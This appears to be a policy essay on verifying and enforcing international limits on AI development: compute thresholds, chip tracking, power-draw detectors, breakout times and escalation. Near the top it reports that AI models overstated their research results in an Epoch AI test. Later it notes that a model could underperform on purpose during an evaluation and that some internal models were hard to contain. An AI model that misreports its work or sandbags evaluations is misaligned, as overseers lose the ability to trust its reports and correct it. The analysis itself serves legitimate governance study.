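The research group Epoch AI tested the inventive part of the work more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended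 AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July, reported a similar finding. Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

AI therefore seems much closer to automating the engineering than the invention. This is some reassurance for anyone who wants to draw the line at full autonomy, but these tests covered only a few tasks, and developers have since released stronger models.

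### Stages of automated research

The middle-power agreement deals with gradual change by setting several red lines, with heavier penalties for crossing the later ones. The coalition would aim to act while some of the research still needed people, before a leader could make its lead permanent.

The coalition could draw two lines, the first where AI agents run experiments that people have designed, and the second where the agents choose the experiments and train their own successors. A country that crossed the first line would face a limited penalty, such as a trade restriction, and have a clear reason to stop before the second. The coalition could also enforce the first line on weaker evidence, because a mistaken trade restriction does far less harm than a mistaken attack on a data centre.

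The coalition would still have to find out how much of a secretive lab's research was done by AI, and a lab could disguise this by keeping people nominally in charge or describing the work as ordinary software testing. Also, if the lowest line were AI writing most of a leading lab's code, Google would already have crossed it, and the United States would be in breach from the day the coalition formed.

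### Limits on computing

MIRI's draft treaty limits the computing that goes into a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what the model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. Computing is also a reasonable guide to ability. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train models and their performance on standard benchmarks. The draft sets these thresholds:

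| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training runs | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training runs | Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Chips in one place or working together | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

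The main ban starts at less compute than was used to train models that were already public by August 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models. Developers have released many of them openly, so nobody could recall those anyway. The limit on post-training is meant to stop people from making large improvements to existing models.

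The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. Under MAIM, a government would have to prove intent before it could call a project a bid for dominance.

The limits on training and on chips fit together. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At full use they would need:

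10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Real training runs do not keep chips fully busy. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use but get the same durations because they also assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore enter the monitored range within about a week, but its owner would need two years to break the main ban.

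The cluster limit does much less to enforce the ban on large post-training runs. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a small group could train a powerful open model past the legal limit without owning enough chips to have to declare them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours at full speed, so a monthly inspection would come long after a breach was over. Enforcing the limit at sites of that size therefore depends on continuous monitoring.

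A developer might try to evade the limits by spreading training over many small clusters. If a hundred sites with 16 H100s each could work together without losing speed, they would finish a 10^24 run in about a week. The draft counts chips as a single cluster if they share fast connections or work on the same task, and it bans research into methods that would make such distributed training practical. To close a loophole over number formats, it also requires developers to count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

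A training limit does not capture what a model gains by spending longer on each answer, as OpenAI's o-series and later reasoning models do. Scher and colleagues accept that this could weaken their plan. They think the limits would probably be enough if states adopted them soon, but could become too weak if states delayed.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued for three years, developers could use 1/27 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) of a fixed computing limit to reach the capability that required the full limit at the start.

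| Years from now | A 10^24 FLOP run would match one that today takes | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 27 days |

After three years, a developer who obeyed the limit could build a model that would need 27 times as much computing today. To keep the original level of protection, states would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100. Within five years, they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

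A stricter limit would not delay dangerous models for long. Suppose the danger starts with models that would take 10^26 FLOP to train today. A limit of 10^24 would keep developers from building such models for about four years, and each further tenfold cut would add only about two more. States would also have to regulate far more harmless work each time they lowered the limit.

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, nearly two years of average progress in one step. A new idea of the same size could shorten a two-year run on 16 H100s to about 100 days with little warning. An intelligence recursion that compressed ten years of threefold annual improvements into one would cut the computing needed by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. Progress might well hit limits before then, but a ceiling on computing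 clearly can't remain effective for long if automated research continues below it.

### Restrictions on research

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Its Article VIII covers research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods designed to evade the limits, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and designs for more powerful or efficient chips. Efficient chips are a concern because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Officials would divide restricted work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which they would stop. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

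Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the rules might have to be fairly broad within it. The rules would probably restrict some useful work, since a technique that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans might also help a general model learn from less data. AI services that remained legal would also have to run on chips that used more electricity than necessary.

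The restrictions would also limit what people can say. One American precedent is the "born secret" rule of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, created it. The courts never settled whether this was constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which had planned to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A similar rule for AI would affect many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences.

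Even a complete ban on human research might not be enough now. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that running existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is harder to defend when AI writes most of a leading lab's code. If an agreement let today's models keep running, they could do the research that people were banned from doing, unless states also monitored inference. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring inference much harder than monitoring training, which is one reason they want states to stop early.

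### Limits on measured capability

A limit on what models can do would address the danger most directly. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* called on governments in March 2024 to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing or capability. But capability tests come late, because a developer can run them only once it has something to test. Abecassis adds that further training and better supporting software can make a model considerably more capable after it has passed.

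Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would stop even if the tests worked. They criticise plans for a voluntary halt once a model shows hazardous abilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. A test that finds them could make a government keener to continue.

OpenAI has proposed a more general measure, perplexity. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits that use it as the shared metric, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a lower score is better. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

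On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI labs agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

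OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used a test set of internal code that it keeps out of training. It reports the results as loss, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Under the plan proposed by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, labs would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

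A limit based on a model's loss would fix the main weakness of a FLOP limit, which is that developers can get around it with more efficient algorithms. If a better algorithm reached the same loss with a tenth of the computing, the loss limit would still apply. Developers can also often forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs, which is much harder for a specific skill such as finding software vulnerabilities.

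Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with his company's loss figures and with objections to the measure. Each lab tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. A shared test could solve this, but someone would have to keep it secret from every lab and correct for differences in how models divide text into fragments. A lab could also submit a weaker model or make its best one underperform, so an outside examiner would need a way to check for both.

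A more serious objection from Kaplan is that perplexity measures a model only after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs and can make it much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan expects that if labs agreed to cap only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous.

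MIRI's limit does not have this gap, because it also counts the computing used for reinforcement learning. But it does not account for better algorithms, as a perplexity limit would. A regime that used both limits would be harder to evade than one that used either alone. States would also need someone to check the results. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the labs.

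### Should the line be precise?

Abecassis sees MAIM's main flaw as its lack of clear red lines that rivals can monitor. He would draw the line earlier, at something visible from outside, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centres. That would give rivals more time and better evidence, but states would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. MIRI's draft, which he helped write, follows similar reasoning.

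Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines fixed in advance. American warnings of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack leave the threshold vague, and no rival seems interested in testing it. Laws often rely on words such as "reasonable", while tax law is unusually precise and fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. They think governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through continuing talks, or through mild sabotage if talks failed.

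The comparison with tax law shows a real drawback of precise limits. A developer that knows the limit is 10^24 FLOP can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^23, as a taxpayer can arrange income to fall just below a threshold. The other two comparisons are less convincing. An attack that blacks out a country is sudden and obvious, whereas a lab can automate its research gradually. And "reasonable" works in law because a court can decide what it means and both sides have to accept the decision, but rival governments have no such court.

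A vague line may make a developer more cautious, since it can't be sure how far it can safely go, but it also makes a nervous rival more likely to see a breach where there was none. How much that mistake matters depends on the response. A rough line may be good enough to trigger a trade restriction, because a state can withdraw one that it imposed by mistake. A missile strike needs a line that both governments would recognise when someone crossed it, because the strike can't be undone.

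## How would violations be detected?

A ban does not deter anyone who expects to break it undetected. False alarms also weaken it, because states that comply need to know that others will not act against them. A government that accepts weaker evidence of violations so that it misses fewer of them will usually raise more false alarms.

In an AI Frontiers essay, Jason Ross Arnold based his case against MAIM on the difficulty of detecting violations. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was advancing rapidly, when it was preparing a national cloud service, or they might overlook a powerful new model design. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, which also comes from algorithms and data. Breakthroughs may come too fast for analysts to follow. The work is spread across many labs, some with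 several sites. And espionage can provoke a rival, since a spy who can measure a lab's progress may also be able to steal its work. His best example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations even though American intelligence had probably watched Chinese AI for a decade.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, but that doesn't make ambiguous satellite images easier to interpret. The important question is how much better an agreed system of checks could detect violations than espionage does. Researchers began to measure parts of this in 2026.

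A hypothetical example shows why a regime needs several independent checks. Suppose that two of 1,000 large data centres are breaking the rules, and that a detection method flags 90% of violators and 1% of compliant sites. It will flag about two violators and ten compliant sites, so roughly six out of seven alarms will be false. If the flagged sites are then checked with a second method that has the same error rates, about 94% of those flagged again will be violators, provided the two methods' errors are independent. A single alarm therefore justifies an inspection but is very weak grounds for a military strike.

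### Counting new chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A state may be able to hide a data centre, and better methods of distributed training could let it spread training across many small ones, but the chips all come from a narrow supply chain.

Under Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and installation at a declared site. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the TSMC process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the presence of this memory helps inspectors tell AI chips from smartphone chips. A plant would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track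 its output. The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country could join the agreement, use the equipment to build up its own factories, and then leave.

Monitoring chip production is probably the strongest part of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge it technically sufficient today because governments could halt production as a last resort and nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's controls, and China has a growing chip industry. Production monitoring also does not cover chips that buyers already have.

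### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

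Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment looks like what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records become less useful at about the same size, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

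These results apply only to sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, the draft requires states to declare clusters of more than 16 H100s, several hundred times smaller than anything a satellite can reliably find. Finding clusters of fewer than about 1,000 H100s depends on sales records, tax inspectors, police and informants, and therefore on the government of the country where the chips are.

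### Gathering chips in declared sites

Under Article V, each member would therefore have 120 days to locate its chip clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. They would count broken chips as working until inspectors had watched their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

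Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to start with the largest sites, covering those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take two years, which seems to conflict with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. But most of the world's AI computing is in a few large sites, so monitoring would cover most of the chips within the first days.

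Governments could start this with existing powers. It would work well against companies and universities, which have reason to obey the law, but much less well against a government that wanted to keep a reserve of chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that armed forces may refuse to open their data centres to foreigners. Even an honest state would then struggle to prove that it had no hidden chips.

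### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Article VII lists inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and checks of the operator's own records. If these can't show which is taking place, the operator has to switch the chips off.

In one approach, which Scher and Thiergart describe as a form of accounting, the operator logs everything its chips do. Inspectors re-run a sample of the work to confirm the log, and the two sides check that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The re-runs require a computing facility that both governments trust with their secrets, and none exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking records at the link between a data centre and the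 outside world, so that inspectors would not need a processor that both sides trust.

A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely but give each group only a low-bandwidth connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. The limit would stop a large site from working as one machine. But a single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of full speed could still pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would have to watch the groups as well.

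The newest trials measure electricity. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current drawn during permitted work, with no examples of training. The model detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two other trials that Kimpson cites identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell to around half under some disguises that were new to their classifiers.

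This is impressive for a sensor that needs no access to the chip's software, but the test used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. If every chip at a 100,000-chip site had its own sensor with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips. A real training run should produce such patterns, but nobody has yet tested detecting them at that scale.

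Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method. Inspectors must first record permitted work on the operator's own machine, and an operator who secretly trains a model during that recording can cause the detector to treat training as permitted work. In one test, 90 seconds' worth of training data in the part of the recording that sets the alarm threshold was enough to make the detector miss one kind of hidden training. The detector still recognised openly run training, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would need complete control of the machine during the recording.

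Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can do the declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work, while the meter shows a normal total. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case calculation could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to deceive hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to about 6%.

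If the same six per cent limit applied at a site with 100,000 H100s, an operator could hide the equivalent of almost 6,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about two days. Inspectors therefore need to recognise the kind of work as well as measure its amount, and the two power studies are most useful together.

Better devices may eventually replace much of the monitoring that people would do on site. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of research. Until those methods are ready, a treaty would depend on people monitoring sites in person.

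### Asking the people who do the work

Hardware checks can't detect new ideas, so under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. A researcher's home government could sit in on the interviews to prevent abuse.

Monitoring AI researchers could begin immediately. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant people, a manageable number to monitor. A secret project that hired many of them would leave gaps elsewhere, and a famous researcher who stopped publishing and moved to a military town would attract attention. Interviews would be less effective against a few loyal people with a prepared story, and Scher concedes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable.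 Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty.

Scher suggests examining the code of every substantial training run at declared sites as a second line of defence. A secret team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit the discovery. If an unfamiliar technique appeared in the code at a declared site, inspectors would have evidence of forbidden research even if they had never found the team. This would not catch a state that also had a large hidden cluster.

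Of the 28 methods he reviews, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective at detecting secret projects. Article X of the draft would cancel contracts that forbid people to report violations, outlaw retaliation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher points to an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft does not include such payments, and Scher and colleagues note that they could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

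An informant may be the only source inside a closed military site, and someone who believes the project could kill everyone has a strong motive to speak. But a government can choose its staff for loyalty and threaten their relatives. Informants will also become scarcer if AI takes over the research, because a project that once needed 500 people might need 20.

### Satellites, spies and surprise visits

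National technical means, such as satellites and intercepted communications, are the most mature instruments because states already use them and need nobody's permission. Article X would forbid members to interfere with one another's satellites and sensors or to deliberately conceal activity from them. Camouflage would itself be a violation, so a state that found a disguised data centre could complain without proving what was happening inside. The United States and China would also receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned, unfiltered, and could draw their own conclusions.

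These tools are good at finding large buildings, power lines and unusual purchases, but poor at finding small clusters or new algorithms. A state can rarely show others its best evidence without revealing how it was collected.

A challenge inspection can turn a suspicion into evidence that others can see. If the treaty's council approved a request for one, the suspected country would have 24 hours to open the site. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Inspectors would know at once whether they were inside a data centre, because the racks and cooling systems are so distinctive.

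Inspectors who arrive for a challenge inspection after 24 hours' notice would be more likely to find undeclared hardware, which is slow to move, than to learn what it had been used for. During the notice period, the operator could delete files or send them elsewhere over the internet. A site with 100,000 H100s could also complete more than three times the forbidden amount of training in those 24 hours. Challenge inspections therefore can't replace permanent monitoring at known sites.

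### Cases that could escape every check

Distributed training is the most direct way to evade a system that monitors large sites. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for the traffic this training creates. A skilled state might disguise the traffic, and lowering the size limit would require inspecting many more people. Frontier companies were still publishing better methods of distributed training in 2026.

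Small teams with better algorithms would be even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster a state would have to declare. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale. How much protection this gives depends on how fast algorithms improve. MIRI assumes that computing needs fall threefold each year, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. The highest is 60-fold. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 H100s today would, a year from now, take 12 days.

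Finished models create a different problem because they can run on a few chips. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training, so a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it to its rivals. Inspectors would have to monitor inference on almost every cluster able to run the model, and users could disguise what they were asking it to do. Barnett concludes that a regime is much more likely to succeed if it stops such models before anyone trains them.

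Detecting violations may already be difficult. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A foreign government that judged American AI by its public products would underestimate it. The US government could also underestimate it unless the companies kept it informed. Barnett recommends compulsory reports on capabilities, protection for employees who speak out, and possibly resident inspectors. These measures would help each government understand its own companies, but rivals would still have to decide whether to believe what that government told them.

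### How quickly could a state break out?

A government might also break the rules openly. Suppose it expels the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s and runs the chips at 40% of full speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same calculation for smaller sites shows how breakout time compares with the chance of finding a site that a state has not declared.

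| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Would satellites find an undeclared site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Probably, even if its owner tried to hide it |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | Usually, unless its owner hid it well |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unlikely |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | No |

A hidden site small enough to escape satellites would need years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would give spies and informants time to find it. It could break the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month, but developers had already released models trained with that much compute before MIRI wrote its draft. The more worrying cases are a well-hidden site of 10,000 chips or more, and a large declared site that a government seizes.

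A seizure is easy to detect, because the inspectors know as soon as guards escort them out. Responding in time is harder, because other states have about a month to agree on a response and carry it out if the danger begins near 10^26 FLOP, though nobody knows whether it does. The government that seized the chips would also need data, working code and time for experiments, which could add months. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, then after three years it could match today's 10^26 FLOP model in about 26 hours. If it already had a dangerous model, it could put the chips to work at once, and further training would pass the draft's separate 10^23 FLOP limit for existing models in about 42 minutes.

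Detection alone therefore can't deter an open breakout. Other states would need a response prepared in advance that they could deliver within days. Gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to watch and disable, but any government that seized them would have a powerful computing cluster already assembled. Scher and colleagues allow for devices that could switch chips off remotely, and mention that the United States and China could each hold a switch for the other's clusters. Such devices would have to resist tampering by engineers of the state that controlled the building, and current chips are not secure enough for that.

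The alternative is to have far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable and because they think monitoring can work. Smaller cuts would still have to be deep to delay a violator much. For a 10^26 FLOP training run to take a year at 40% utilization, a country could have no more than about 8,000 H100s, and the world already has more than 20 million AI chips. A country that keeps a large AI industry will always have a short breakout time, so a treaty that permits such industries has to rely on other countries responding quickly.

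## What would be done to a violator?

Because a breakout might take only about a month, other states would have to decide how to respond before anyone broke the rules. Each of the four proposals has an escalation ladder.

| | MAIM | Middle-power agreement | MIRI's draft | MSADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest steps | Espionage | Tighter export controls | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips | Loss of access to the best AI models, then to all advanced models |
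| Middle steps | Covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks | Targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo | Sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council | Loss of computing power, then remote shutdown of chips |
| Severest steps | Strikes on data centres or their power plants, then wider hostilities | Full economic isolation, with armed self-defence in extreme cases | Protective Actions, meaning cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military force | Missile strikes |
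| Who acts | Any rival | All members together | The council, or a single member in the case of Protective Actions | The organisation, then a group of members, then single states |

Hendrycks and colleagues want every power to know MAIM's escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war. They consider physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary" because the lower rungs should be enough.

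The middle-power agreement would fix a penalty for each breach. This makes the penalty more credible, because governments would not have to debate it in the middle of a crisis, and it spreads any retaliation across the whole coalition. But it also lets a country work out in advance whether a breach is worth the penalty. MSADS would avoid this by leaving its thresholds for intervention vague, though a country might then gamble that no one would intervene.

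Escalating step by step also takes time. If a breakout took 29 days, a rival working through the five steps of MAIM's escalation ladder would have less than six days on average for each, including the time needed to see whether the previous one had worked. In a fast breakout, states would probably have to skip the mild steps.

### Would economic isolation work?

Governments would impose economic penalties more readily than any others, because measures such as export controls are unlikely to provoke a nuclear war. Some of these penalties deprive a project of what it needs. MIRI argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing can deter countries that stay outside. This is persuasive for a country that still has to buy its hardware, but less so for the United States, which already has an enormous stock of chips, or for China, which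 is building up its own chip industry. The early steps in MSADS have a similar limit, because a country that had kept its own chips could manage without the shared organisation's models.

Other penalties hurt the country as a whole. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) identifies 41 critical goods for which China gets more than 80% of its imports from the European Union, and 67 for which the United States does. They include insulin, ingredients for medicines, and specialised farm and factory machinery. The institute considers these goods hard to replace quickly, although a share of imports doesn't show how much a country could make at home. Some, such as insulin, would also be very hard to withhold, because cutting off the supply would endanger patients without slowing any data centres.

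Large economies can absorb a lot of pressure. Bortnik (2025) reports in *Escalating Deterrence* that Russia's income from fossil fuel exports fell in May 2025 to its lowest level since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was still €565 million a day, and Russia was still fighting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. A state close to superintelligence might also expect defiance to bring it lasting dominance over everyone else, which neither Russia nor North Korea expected.

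The earlier toy model can show why timing matters. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and restraint at 5, would lose 10 if its project failed, and gives itself an even chance of success. Without sanctions, the race is worth 50 − 5 = 45. Now suppose sanctions cost it 10 a year until the race ends:

Two-year race: 45 − 20 = 25, so the state races

Five-year race: 45 − 50 = −5, so the state holds back

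Sanctions that would prevent a long race have little effect on a short one, because the state expects to win before the damage builds up. The proposal for a middle-power agreement therefore calls for early pressure, and concedes that even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed that superintelligence was within reach.

The violator would also retaliate. The United States, for example, could threaten coalition members one at a time or offer each a private deal, and the first to give in would get the best terms. Members are protected only as long as they stay united. Economic pressure therefore looks most useful for slowing a project early and for showing that a coalition is serious before it considers harsher measures.

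### Rules for using force

MIRI's draft has the most detailed rules on force. Under Article XII, a member may take a Protective Action if there is credible evidence that someone is doing prohibited work aimed at superintelligence, or is about to. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the treaty. Except in emergencies, milder measures have to come first. The action must be necessary to stop the work and proportionate to it. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical", and may not use the action to take territory or resources or to overthrow a government.

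The attacker also has to publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security allows. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and assets it targets, set out the conditions for ending it, and promise to stop once the target meets them. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its equipment, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

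Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it. The treaty's council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation, including with sanctions.

Similar treaties usually leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think clear consequences deter better, and because written rules can restrain an attacker as well as a violator. The public statement is probably the most useful of these rules. A government under attack has little reason to give in if it thinks the attacks will continue anyway, and it can learn from the statement what would end them.

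The ban on reprisals is weaker than it looks, because a target outside the treaty never agreed to it and a member secretly building superintelligence has already broken a more important commitment. The clause might still help by keeping other countries out of the conflict. Expecting a review afterwards could make a government more careful about its evidence before it acts, though the review couldn't undo the destruction of a data centre.

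The emergency exception is a larger problem. Most breakouts that would justify force would also be urgent, so a government that wanted to skip sanctions could nearly always claim an emergency. The draft also does not require proof of intent, so a company that exceeded the training limits through carelessness could meet the first condition for an attack. Only the tests of necessity and proportion would then protect it.

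### Off-switches and remote sites

Off-switches would give governments an option between sanctions, which may be too weak to stop a determined state, and missiles, which may be too dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues mention three possibilities, although their draft requires none of them. The United States and China could hold permanent off-switches for each other's clusters. Manufacturers could build a lock into every new chip that disables it unless several countries keep renewing its licence. Or countries could put important data centres in a third country, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

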